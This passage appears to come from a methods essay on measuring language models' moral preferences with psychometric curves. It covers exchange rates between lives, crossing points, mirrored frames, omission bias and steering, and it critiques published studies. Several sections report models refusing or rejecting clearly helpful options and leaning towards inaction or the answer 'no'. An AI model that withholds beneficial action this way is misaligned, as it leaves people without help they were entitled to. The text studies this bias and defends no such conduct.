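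However, the second quantity has to enter the choice in a way that lets its weight be separated from the noise. Marks and Vollberg wanted to estimate how heavily models weigh losses against gains. In gambles that involve only losses, that weight multiplies the value of both options, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of the noise. It can be estimated only from gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss.

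Ratios of slopes also fail when a model does not trade one attribute off against another. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) lists cases in which estimates of willingness to pay become meaningless. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, which makes both slopes zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the persona of a student, followed a sharp, rule-like boundary. A model that follows a rule such as always picking the cheaper option has no rate at which it exchanges money for anything else.

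### Exchange rates between lives

The second quantity can be the lives of another group. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a logarithmic utility curve to outcomes of the form "N units of X" and used it to calculate how many units of one good equal a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

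These exchange rates do not depend on the overall noise, but they do depend on the task the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no such task. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature affected the models' preferences much less.

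A shallow logarithmic curve makes a shift of this size easy to produce. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one model's fitted utility was 2.27 for saving 2 humans and 2.91 for saving 60, a rise of about 0.43 per tenfold increase. Raising one group's utility by 0.17 on this curve changes its exchange rate 2.5-fold. The same model's utilities ranged from −2.16, for saving one cockroach, to 2.91, so 0.17 is about 3% of the range. An alarming exchange rate between nationalities can therefore come from a small difference in utility, magnified by weak sensitivity to the number of people saved. The difference may still be real, but a report of an exchange rate ought to give the slope as well.

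### Why the benefit must compete with a cost

Suppose that the batch of medicine is about to expire and nobody else needs it. The right answer to "Should the hospital give it to n people?" is then "yes" at both n = 1 and n = 10,000, because it depends only on whether the benefit is positive. A model that answers "yes" regardless of n is therefore correct, and an evaluator would be wrong to criticise it for scope insensitivity.

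When an option also does harm, the size of its benefit affects the choice, but only near the point where benefit and harm balance. The original medicine example is poorly designed because that point lies outside its range of n, which runs from 10 to 10,000. A model that counts every life equally and has no other scruples should divert the medicine from one patient whenever n is greater than 1, so its curve would be flat at "yes" across the whole range even though it weighs every life. Setting n against 100 other patients instead of one would put the balance point in the middle of the range.

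Nobody knows beforehand at what quantity a model will choose each option half the time, so the range has to be wide and the steps should be multiplicative. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) did this for payments in return for inconvenience, with 100 steps on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000. The payment at which a model accepted half the time differed considerably between models. It was modest for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models and higher for Claude and GPT-4o.

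Questions with no tradeoff are still useful for checking comprehension. Most models in that study tended to reject or undervalue an option that was strictly better than the alternative and required no sacrifice. If a model refuses to give expiring medicine to people who need it, its answers to harder versions of the question are weak evidence of how it weighs lives.

### How the number enters the decision

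The coding g determines where in the range a model's choices can change. The table shows the share of g's total rise, from n = 1 to n = 10,000, that has occurred by each value of n.

| Coding | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, g = n | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Power, g = n^0.2 | 0% | 11% | 28% | 56% | 100% |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

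A test that stops at 100 people covers half of the logarithmic rise but only 1% of the linear one. So a model that gives every additional person the same weight could look less sensitive to numbers than a model that treats going from 1,000 people to 2,000 the same as going from 1 to 2. The evaluator should fit several codings and compare the fits, but not the values of w, because their units differ between codings.

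People are known to compress large numbers. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) reviews research on psychic numbing, the weakening of empathy as the number of people suffering grows. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the term to describe the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. In one experiment, donors gave less to an identified victim when statistics accompanied the story.

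In a language model, the compression could come from how the model handles numbers and have nothing to do with morality. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models space numbers in their internal states on a scale that resembles a logarithmic one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Logarithmic spacing fitted the distances between internal states better than linear spacing at every layer in the main analysis.

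It would be a mistake to read g directly off this geometry. When Cacioli shifted the internal states along the direction that encodes magnitude, the models' comparisons changed a little in early layers and hardly at all in the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. The models also had equally orderly representations of durations and distances, yet Llama 3 and Mistral compared these at chance level. (The questions mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed at conversion.)

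An evaluator needs a control task that uses the same numbers and answer format without the moral content. For the medicine example, the task could ask whether n is larger than 100, with the same two answer labels. If the curve is steep for this comparison but flat for the dilemma, the model can read the number and answer questions about it in that format. If both curves are flat, the evaluator can't infer anything about the model's values from the dilemma.

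When Cacioli asked two models which of two numbers in digits was larger, Llama 3 was right 99.9% of the time and Mistral 50%, because Mistral's choice depended on the position of the options. If the numbers had been numbers of lives, Mistral would have looked completely indifferent to them. Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral had no working way to use magnitudes in comparisons seems too strong, because both models scored above 97% on comparisons of digits in the intervention experiment, which used different prompts. The failure was probably specific to one prompt format, so the control has to match the format of the dilemma exactly.

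The control tests only the ability to tell which of two numbers is larger, such as 1,000 or 100. Weighing them in a trade-off also requires a sense of how far apart they are. A second control could keep the trade-off but use objects instead of people, for example by asking whether a delivery of n boxes justifies hiring a lorry.

### Rating one amount, rating many, and choosing

Another possibility is that the model can use the number but has nothing to compare it with. Marks and Vollberg provide the most direct evidence on this, though they tested sums of money, not lives. Nine post-trained models rated gains and losses from £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each model completed the task as 30 simulated participants, which were separate runs, each with its own random draw of trials.

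When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings were nearly flat, with fitted exponents from 0.01 to 0.37 across the nine models. A sixtyfold increase in money raises the rating by 4% if the exponent is 0.01 and multiplies it by about 4.5 if the exponent is 0.37. The scale's upper limit partly explains the flatness for at least one model. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at 76% of the maximum on average, which left little room to rate larger gains higher, and it gave gains of £6 or more the maximum rating.

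The two models that also rated all the amounts together gave nearly linear ratings in that condition (exponents of 0.87 to 0.98). But the format also changed, because the model returned its ratings as a single list. To control for this, Marks and Vollberg ran a third condition in which the amounts came one at a time and the model could see its own earlier ratings. The exponents were then 0.34 to 0.56, between a fifth and a half of the way from the separate to the joint condition. They take this as evidence that comparison makes the ratings more linear. It is good evidence that comparison explains part of the effect, but the rest could come from the list format or from seeing every amount before giving the first rating.

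A second experiment, about share price movements, gave the same ordering. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for separate ratings, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 for joint ratings.

The choices of five models tracked expected value closely despite their compressed ratings. Two more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, followed it loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble on 83.5% of the trials where it was worth more than the sure sum and on 10.8% of those where it was worth less. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 73.0% and 21.2%. The remaining two models tracked expected value poorly. Llama 4 Maverick turned down most gambles in both cases, taking 31.9% and 22.8% of them, and GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure sum.

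A flat set of ratings is therefore weak evidence that a quantity plays no part in a model's decisions. Marks and Vollberg do not infer that models have separate values for ratings and choices, since a choice always supplies a comparison and an isolated rating does not. How far the result carries over to lives is uncertain, because expected value is a standard calculation that will have appeared many times in a model's training data, while there is no agreed formula for how many lives justify taking medicine from a patient. The amounts also varied by less than a factor of 100.

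An evaluator can easily set up the same contrast for a dilemma by asking about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people in separate conversations, and then about all four in one prompt. If the curve is flat in the first case and steep in the second, the model can use the number once it has a point of reference. This interpretation calls for some caution, because listing four versions of a dilemma that differ only in the number also strongly suggests that the number should matter.

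### When a flat curve expresses a principle

A model could pass all these controls, reading the numbers correctly and trading lives against money at a steady rate, and still answer "no" to the medicine question at every n. It may be following a moral principle that makes the number irrelevant. At least two such principles have serious defenders. One forbids using a person merely as a means to help others. The other, scepticism about aggregation, holds that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers. The philosopher John Taurek, who defended this view in 1977, would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five with a scarce drug.

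Some evidence suggests that models rank a prohibition above the total amount of harm. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten models with up to 26 billion parameters. Without further instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing overall harm. If that ranking were strict, no number of people helped could justify a direct harm, and the curve would be flat. However, Singh and colleagues counted every refusal and unreadable reply as a choice not to act. This is defensible if the aim is to score consequences, but it makes a model that declines to answer look like one that follows a prohibition on direct harm.

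Their second condition is more useful here. They stated a ranking of moral priorities in the prompt and checked whether the model followed it. An evaluator could likewise tell a model to minimise the number of deaths and then repeat the medicine question at every n. If a slope appears, the model can use the number, and its flat default has some other cause, such as a principle or a leaning towards inaction. If the curve stays flat, the model is probably not using the number. Singh and colleagues conclude that models handle prohibitions better than comparisons of harm, because most scored 0.87 to 0.99 with rankings that put direct harm first and 0.72 to 0.93 with rankings based on harm reduction. But they warn that scores on different rankings are not comparable, so these figures give little support to that conclusion.

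An instruction cannot reveal which principle a model follows. For that, the evaluator needs pairs of scenarios with the same numbers, in which only one of the candidate principles applies to one member of the pair. Four scenarios are enough for a start, each setting n people against 100:

- Same patients: 10,000 people have a disease. One treatment would save 100 of them at random, and the other would save n of them at random.
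- Two clinics: one batch of medicine can go to a clinic with 100 patients or to a clinic with n patients. Nobody has a prior claim to it.
- Diversion: the batch is already due to go to 100 patients, who will die if the hospital sends it to n others.
- Killing: the hospital can make medicine for n people only by killing 100 patients and using their blood.

| What the model does | Same patients | Two clinics | Diversion | Killing |
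|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs numbers in every case | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Never uses people merely as means | rises | rises | rises | flat |
| Never takes treatment from a patient | rises | rises | flat | flat |
| Never adds up losses across people | rises | flat | flat | flat |
| Gives numbers no weight | flat | flat | flat | flat |

In the diversion case, the 100 patients die as a side effect of the rescue, whereas in the killing case the rescue requires their bodies. A curve that rises in the diversion case but is flat in the killing case suggests a ban on using people as means, since insensitivity to numbers would flatten both curves.

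Scepticism about aggregation is harder to separate from insensitivity, because both predict a flat curve whenever different groups compete. The first two scenarios can separate them. In the same-patients scenario, a larger n gives each of the 10,000 people a better chance of survival, so a sceptic can favour the larger number for each person's sake without adding up benefits across people. A model whose curve rises in that scenario and is flat for the two clinics is at least behaving as a sceptic would.

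In the two-clinics case, the sceptic may think neither option is better, but a forced choice doesn't allow that answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. A model that would otherwise give a neutral answer must pick an option under forced choice, and its picks then add noise or follow the order of the options. Offering a neutral answer in the two-clinics case would show whether a curve that is flat at 50% reflects a refusal to rank the options.

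Testing less extreme principles requires other pairs. Many people think that no number of headaches could outweigh a death, but that saving five lives is better than saving one. A model whose choices fit this view should have a flat curve when the choice is between n people with headaches and one dying patient, and a rising curve when it is between n dying patients and one. A prohibition may also stop applying when the stakes become catastrophic, so a curve that is flat up to 10,000 might begin to rise at some larger number.

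One weakness of the killing scenario is that a model may refuse to discuss killing patients for reasons unrelated to means and ends. The killing and diversion scenarios also both have a default, in which the hospital leaves things as they are, while the first two scenarios do not. A strong enough inaction bias would therefore flatten the last two curves and leave the first two intact, as would a rule against taking treatment from patients. Distinguishing the bias from the rule requires a version in which inaction leads to the opposite outcome, like the mirrored frames that *OMIT the Action* (2026) constructs from existing dilemmas.

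## The crossing point: telling a preference for inaction from a valuation

It is tempting to read a crossing point as a price. Suppose a batch of medicine is due to go to 100 patients, and a model is as likely to divert it as not when 1,000 others would benefit. An evaluator might conclude that the model counts each patient as heavily as ten of the others. But in the choice formula, the two responses are equally likely when

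w·g(n) = C − k

The predicted rate depends on the cost C and the fixed leaning k only through their difference, C − k. Suppose g is the base-10 logarithm, the noise s is 1, w = 3, and the crossing point is 100 people. Then C − k = 6. Models with C = 6 and k = 0, C = 4 and k = −2, and C = 0 and k = −6 all fit this, and they predict the same rate at every n. Yet in the third model the patients' deaths carry no cost, and there is only a strong leaning against acting.

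Comparing crossing points between models is also risky, because a leaning of k moves the crossing point by −k/w on the logarithmic scale. The same leaning therefore moves the crossing point further when w, the weight a model gives to the number, is smaller. Without a leaning, each model in the table would be evenly split at 100 people.

| Weight w | Crossing point with k = 0 | Crossing point with k = −1 |
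|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 215 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

The model with w = 0.5 has no stronger bias against acting than the others, yet it seems to require almost fifty times as many lives before it acts as the model with w = 3 does.

### Three sources of a shift

Psychophysicists face the same problem when a curve moves sideways. In *The Do’s and Don’ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019) separate three components of a response. Their example is an observer who judges whether a short vertical bar lies to the left or right of the middle of a horizontal line. The sensory component is where the bar appears to be. The decisional component is how the observer divides the apparent positions into "left", "right" and a middle range in which the bar looks centred. This middle range may itself lie off-centre.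 The response component is how the observer answers when the bar falls in the middle range but only "left" and "right" are allowed.

Each component can shift the curve. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana cite an experiment in which instructions about how to answer when unsure moved the 50% point far to the left or right of the true middle, even though the bar and the observers' eyesight stayed the same.

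In a dilemma, the sensory component corresponds to how the model values one outcome relative to the other. The decisional component is the range in which neither outcome seems clearly better, and the response component is the answer the model gives in that range, which might be "no", the first option or whatever leaves things as they are.

Suppose the evidence for diverting the medicine is neutral at 100 people and grows by one unit with each tenfold increase in n, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one unit. The model is undecided whenever the noisy evidence falls between −1 and +1. If it never diverts the medicine when undecided, its crossing point is 1,000 people. If it always diverts when undecided, its crossing point is 10. If it picks at random, the crossing point stays at 100, but the curve there is 39% less steep than if the model were never undecided.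 So the way models handle undecided cases can make their crossing points differ a hundredfold even when they value lives identically, or make a model look less sensitive to numbers than it is.

Allowing the answer "neither is better" would expose the habit, but not whether the undecided range lies off-centre. An off-centre range looks the same as a shift in perception, as in the Müller-Lyer example. *Shifts of the psychometric function* (2013) shows that this limitation is inherent in methods that present a single stimulus per trial. Comparing two stimuli, with a third answer for undecided cases, avoids it. Swapping the two stimuli then separates the observer's bias, which is tied to a position such as "the second one", from a perceptual difference, which moves with the stimulus. For moral dilemmas, an evaluator can swap which outcome follows from doing nothing.

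### Mirrored frames

Mirrored frames are two versions of a dilemma with the same two outcomes, in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. For the medicine, they could be:

- Diversion: the batch is due to go to 100 patients, and a colleague is waiting for instructions. Should the hospital have the colleague send it to n others instead?
- Stopping: the colleague is about to send the 100 patients' batch to n others. Should the hospital stop this?

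Acting gives the medicine to the n others in the diversion question and to the 100 patients in the stopping question. Let v = w·g(n) − C be the strength of the model's preference for the n others to receive it. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so with s = 1

logit P(act | diversion) = k + v

logit P(act | stopping) = k − v

Half the sum of the two logits is therefore the leaning k, and half their difference is the valuation v.

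Suppose a model acts in 30% of its answers to the diversion question and 20% of its answers to the stopping question. The diversion question alone suggests that it favours the 100 patients, while the stopping question alone suggests that it favours the n others. The logits are −0.85 and −1.39, so k ≈ −1.12 and v ≈ +0.27. The model leans strongly towards inaction and slightly prefers helping the n others. Without that leaning, it would divert the medicine 57% of the time.

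With 100 answers per frame, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.17. The leaning is well established, but v could still be zero. An evaluator would need about 150 answers per frame for the 95% interval around v to exclude zero.

Repeating both questions over a range of n gives two curves. The diversion curve rises and crosses one half at g(n) = (C − k)/w, while the stopping curve falls and crosses one half at g(n) = (C + k)/w. The midpoint between them is C/w, where both curves would cross if the model had no leaning. If w = 1, C = 2 and k = −1, the model tends to order a diversion only above 1,000 people and to stop one only below 10, and it mostly leaves things alone in both frames between those numbers. The midpoint on the g scale corresponds to 100 people.

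A model that has no preference when the number of people is between 10 and 1,000, and does nothing in those cases, would have the same two crossing points. So k includes what a model does when it has no preference, unless the evaluator also offers a neutral answer.

The arithmetic assumes that the frames differ only in their default. *OMIT the Action* gives sensible rules for this. The same people appear in both versions, and in the stopping version the act is ready but not yet complete. The person about to carry it out is never the decision-maker's superior, because a model that defers to authority would look like one that prefers inaction.

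Who has a prior claim to the batch also matters. If the mirrored version said that the batch was due to go to the n others, a rule against taking treatment from a patient would forbid acting in both frames and so look exactly like an inaction bias. In the stopping question above, the 100 patients keep their claim, so the rule gives no reason to let the colleague proceed.

Even then, a negative k need not be an error. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with this view could refuse to order the diversion, because it would kill the 100 patients, and also refuse to stop it, because that would cost the n others their lives. One way to test for this is to repeat the pair with a choice that harms nobody, such as which of two harmless parcels to send first. A leaning that persists there has little to do with the ethics of harm. (The CNI model from moral psychology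 also has a parameter for a general preference for inaction.)

### Omission bias in language models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models either gave advice or took the role of a research participant. They preferred inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, were also biased towards the word "no". The evidence suggests that fine-tuning for use as a chatbot produces both biases.

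An example from 404 Media's report on the study shows how a bias toward answering "no" differs from a bias toward inaction. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A model that answers "no" to both has given opposite advice, first to stay and then to leave. The second question reverses the wording, but staying is still the passive option, so a model that simply preferred inaction would answer "no" and then "yes".

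Mirrored frames reverse the default but usually keep the same wording, so "no" means inaction in both frames. A preference for inaction then has the same effect as a preference for "no", and k includes both. To separate them, an evaluator has to vary the default and the wording independently, which takes four questions, one for each combination.

*OMIT the Action* criticises the earlier work for relying on only 13 paired vignettes, and offers 218 pairs. They come from a set of 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, which GPT-5 rewrote as mirrored frames. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it humanely. The friend waits for the driver's word in one version and is about to proceed unless the driver objects in the other. Eight models answered yes or no to each version, without writing any reasoning. The omission bias rate, the share of pairs in which a model chose inaction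 both times, ranged from 0.06 to 0.55.

This rate is a poor measure of the leaning because it also depends on how strongly the model prefers one of the outcomes. A respondent with no leaning and no preference acts half the time in each frame, so it chooses inaction in both frames 25% of the time if its answers to the two are independent. The table shows how the rate varies with k and v under the same assumption.

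| k | v | Double inaction | Double action | Same outcome chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| −1.12 | 0.27 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| −1.12 | 4 | 5% | 1% | 94% |

The last two rows have the same leaning, but double inaction is about ten times as common when the model has only a slight preference. An unbiased respondent at a tie shows double inaction more often than a strongly biased one with a clear preference.

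The rate of double action solves the problem. Multiplying the odds of acting in the two frames cancels v, which leaves

k = ½ ln(double action / double inaction)

If k is the same in every scenario, this also holds for the totals, however much v varies between scenarios. The next table applies this result to the results in *OMIT the Action*.

| Model | Double inaction | Double action | Same outcome chosen twice | Implied k |
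|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | +0.6 |

These values of k are rough, because the leaning probably varies between scenarios and some double-action rates rest on very few cases (two for Gemma 3 12B and three for Qwen3.5 27B). Even so, they affect how to interpret a result in *OMIT the Action*, which reports that the larger model has the lower omission bias rate in all three families with two sizes. For Gemma and Llama, the implied leaning is also weaker in the larger model. For Qwen3.5 it appears to be stronger, so the larger model's lower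 rate would reflect firmer preferences between outcomes rather than less reluctance to act.

Five further models had omission bias rates of 0.06 to 0.25, which the paper takes as evidence that they also have omission bias. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6, which chose double inaction at least ten times as often as double action. But GPT-4o chose double inaction in 6.0% of pairs and double action in 8.7%, and the corresponding figures for Grok 4.3 were 11.9% and 14.7%, so neither model shows an overall preference for inaction.

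The same problem affects the selection of scenarios. Five versions of GPT-4.1 mini, each told to reason from a different moral philosophy, answered all 657 usable pairs, and the benchmark keeps the pairs on which they favoured opposite outcomes. The average omission bias rate was 0.30 on the chosen pairs and 0.12 on a sample of the rest. *OMIT the Action* treats this difference as evidence that the method finds scenarios that elicit the bias. But the contested scenarios are probably closer to a tie for the tested models too, which would raise the rate even if k stayed the same. Comparing double-action rates on the chosen and rejected pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

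### Interventions that overshoot

Four changes to the prompt had mixed effects on the eight models. The table gives their average rates.

| Prompt | Double inaction | Double action | Same outcome chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
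| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step cut the rate of double inaction by more than half, but it also more than doubled the rate of double action. Of 517 cases in which a model had chosen inaction twice, 270 became consistent and 73 turned into double action. For Gemma 3 27B, double inaction fell from 29.8% to 3.7% while double action rose from 4.6% to 23.4%, so the implied k went from −0.9 to +0.9, a bias of about the same size but toward action.

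Llama 3.1 70B shows more clearly why the omission bias rate shouldn't be used as a target. The prompt that asked for a moral principle cut the model's rate from 11.0% to 1.4%, but double action rose from 4.6% to 19.4%, and the share of pairs in which the model chose the same outcome twice fell from 84.4% to 79.2%.

*OMIT the Action* suggests that stating a principle before answering helps, while answering first leads models to rationalise their initial reluctance. The averages fit this account, but the prompts also differ in other ways, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate of double inaction rose from 49.1% to 89.6% when it was asked to state a principle first. A leaning measured without reasoning therefore can't be used to predict how the same model behaves when it reasons before answering.

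### A scale with a known zero

In a dilemma, nobody knows the right value of C. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using practical questions for which a rule can calculate whether acting helps. Their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Each situation lies up to three steps from normal, and each tool moves it by one to three steps in a known direction. The evidence for acting is

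ΔU = (distance from normal before) − (distance from normal after)

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room back to normal, so ΔU = +2. In a dangerously wet room, which is already three steps from normal, it increases the distance from normal to five steps, so ΔU = −2. An ice bath that cools by two steps takes someone from one step too hot to one step too cold, so ΔU = 0. "Yes" is correct only when ΔU is above zero. Language models classified the tools, and the rule determined the correct answers to all 1,880 questions.

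To each model's answers, Dong and colleagues fitted the curve

P(Yes | ΔU) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a is the sensitivity and τ is the crossing point. A positive τ means that the model says "yes" less readily than the rule prescribes, which the paper calls conservative. "Separating value sensitivity from response bias with psychometric functions" tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Of the 39 that answered without reasoning, 21 had a well-determined crossing point, and it was positive in 18. Size does not explain the differences, since two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

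Because τ is the leaning divided by the slope, two models can have the same crossing point but different leanings. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5 9B both cross at about +2.9, but their slopes are 0.34 and 0.66. The fitted log-odds of "yes" at ΔU = 0 are therefore −1.0 for Gemma and −1.9 for Qwen. Dong and colleagues note that τ falls as models get larger within a family partly because the larger models have steeper slopes.

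In the original wording, "yes" always means "use the tool", so τ could also reflect a preference for answering "no". To check this, 16 models answered the question in three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours using it. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "no", the crossing point is τ_d + b in the original wording and τ_d − b in the reversed ones. As with mirrored frames, half the sum of the two crossing points is τ_d and half their difference is b.

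For Qwen3.5 9B, the original crossing point in this run was +3.37, which splits into τ_d = +0.32 and b = +3.04. Nearly all of its apparent caution was a preference for "no". The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4 32B. The other twelve models stayed conservative after the correction. Gemma 3 27B's crossing point rose from +2.45 to +3.42 because a slight preference for "yes" had made it look less cautious than it was. Fits to the reversed wordings are noisier, and values beyond 3 lie outside the tested range, so only their sign is reliable.

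A positive τ_d does not establish a leaning towards inaction, because the rule sets the zero point for the evaluator, and the model's may be different. The model's answers may reflect considerations that the rule leaves out, such as side effects or a better tool. For example, Qwen3.5 27B, answering without reasoning, rejected a rivet gun for a very loose joint. This is a missed opportunity under the rule, but a person might also reject the rivet gun because rivets are permanent. Such considerations belong in C, but they cannot be separated from k while the default is fixed. A mirrored version, in which someone will use the tool unless stopped, would test directly for a leaning towards inaction.

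### The sign of the evidence and its size

The curve fits the answers less well than the crossing points suggest. The table shows the median rate of "yes" across the 21 models.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median "yes" rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of "yes" answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model answered "yes" reliably more often at the larger of two positive values, or at the less harmful of two negative ones. A step function predicted answers to new questions about as well as the logistic curve. Dong and colleagues conclude that models respond to the sign of the evidence but not to its size.

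As with the expiring medicine, the right answer depends only on the sign, so an ideal respondent would also produce a step, though from 0% to 100%. That makes this result less of a failure than it sounds. The height of the steps is still odd, because noisy judgements of how much a tool helps should produce fewer mistakes when the evidence is strong, and here mistakes did not become less frequent.

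The likely reason is that most of the variation lies between questions. When Dong and colleagues ran nine models a second time, the models gave the same answers to 93–100% of the questions. So a model with a "yes" rate of 46% at ΔU = +3 almost always accepts some helpful tools and almost always rejects others, for reasons that ΔU does not capture.

The test also gives models little information about size. The prompt describes the state as "slightly", "very" or "dangerously" abnormal, and the model must infer the tool's strength from its name. Another language model that classified a sample of the tools chose the same strength for only 67% of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that models would ignore the difference between 10 and 10,000 lives when the prompt states the number and the trade-off makes it relevant. However, the yes/no format does not seem to hide a finer judgement.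 JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, showed the same step, and its ratings of the tools on a verbal scale tracked the size of the evidence only slightly better.

The step is also one unit lower than the rule implies. Models accepted tools that overshoot and leave the situation no better about as often as they accepted helpful ones. Every question with ΔU = 0 in the main set is a slight overshoot, so the data cannot show whether the models are too lenient or the rule is too strict. The models did mostly reject tools when nothing was wrong, with a median "yes" rate of 8%.

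In nine of the 21 models, the rate of "yes" never reached one half at any value of ΔU. A logistic function always crosses one half somewhere, so the fit gave these models a crossing point that does not appear in their answers. If the upper plateau is flat at 40%, no amount of evidence would bring such a model to an even split, and a τ of +2.9 does not mean that the model needs 2.9 units of evidence before it acts. Dong and colleagues recognise this and interpret only the sign and rank of τ. The sign is informative for these nine models, which answered "no" to most of the tools that would have helped.

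The same problem can arise with lives. If a model's rate of diverting the medicine rises from 5% to 35% and levels off, a logistic fit may still place the crossing point, where the model would divert the medicine half the time, at 80,000 people. An evaluator should report that such a crossing point lies beyond the tested range or may not exist.

### Moving the criterion

If the leaning and the sensitivity are separate properties of a model, it should be possible to change one without the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They derived the vector from the difference between a model's activations for its own "yes" and "no" answers to the tool questions, without using the correct answers.

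They then applied it to five models on a different benchmark, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when a request needs one. All five shifted towards acting. The Mistral Small release with the conservative crossing point went from calling the tool in 37% of cases to 55%, and its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four points in any model, because the extra correct calls came with extra false alarms. d′ stayed stable partly because they considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value. In a larger group of 16 models, eleven shifted significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed the main checks against random vectors and against vectors for refusal and similar traits.

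Stronger evidence came from training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the steering unnecessary. On tool questions not used in training, τ fell from +2.17 to +0.30 in Gemma 3 12B and from +2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3 8B, which went from conservative to permissive. No model's slope changed significantly. On five other benchmarks, the AUC, which does not depend on the criterion, stayed within about 0.01 of its original value.

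Most of the shift on the tool questions was a new preference for "yes". After training, Qwen3 8B favoured using the tool 30 percentage points more often in the original wording but 11 points less often in the reversed wordings. A greater readiness to act would have raised both. But the preference for "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect of training, because on two benchmarks without a yes/no answer, the trained models moved further towards acting than copies that had learned only to favour "yes".

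Reasoning can also move the crossing point. In Qwen3.5 27B, it lowered τ from +2.67 to +1.57 with almost no change in slope, and τ fell by similar amounts in three other Qwen models. Qwen3 32B became slightly more conservative.

Although a leaning can be moved and measured, the data give little support for estimating it once for each model and subtracting it from the results of every moral test. Across 18 models, τ on the tool questions was almost uncorrelated with c on two of four other benchmarks about when to act and only weakly correlated on a third. The correlation of 0.51 on the fourth depended on three models. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the leaning in a medical dilemma from mirrored frames of that dilemma.

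## The CNI model: consequences, norms and inaction

Mirrored frames separate a leaning towards inaction from a preference between outcomes, but a moral norm can still distort the result unless the evaluator words both frames carefully. Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to analyse people's answers to moral dilemmas, and it has a separate parameter for norms. C is the probability that consequences determine the answer, and N is the probability that a moral norm determines it if consequences don't. I is the probability of choosing inaction when neither does.

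In the usual trolley problem, obeying the norm against killing always means doing nothing, and saving the larger number always means acting. Someone who does nothing may be following the norm or may just have a habit of doing nothing, and someone who acts may want to save more people or may merely be willing to harm. Gawronski and colleagues therefore wrote four versions of each dilemma, in which the norm and the consequences vary independently.

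The next table shows the four versions of a dilemma that Wu and Deng gave to language models in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (2025). The respondent is the president, and a guerrilla group threatens to behead a journalist unless the government pays a ransom.

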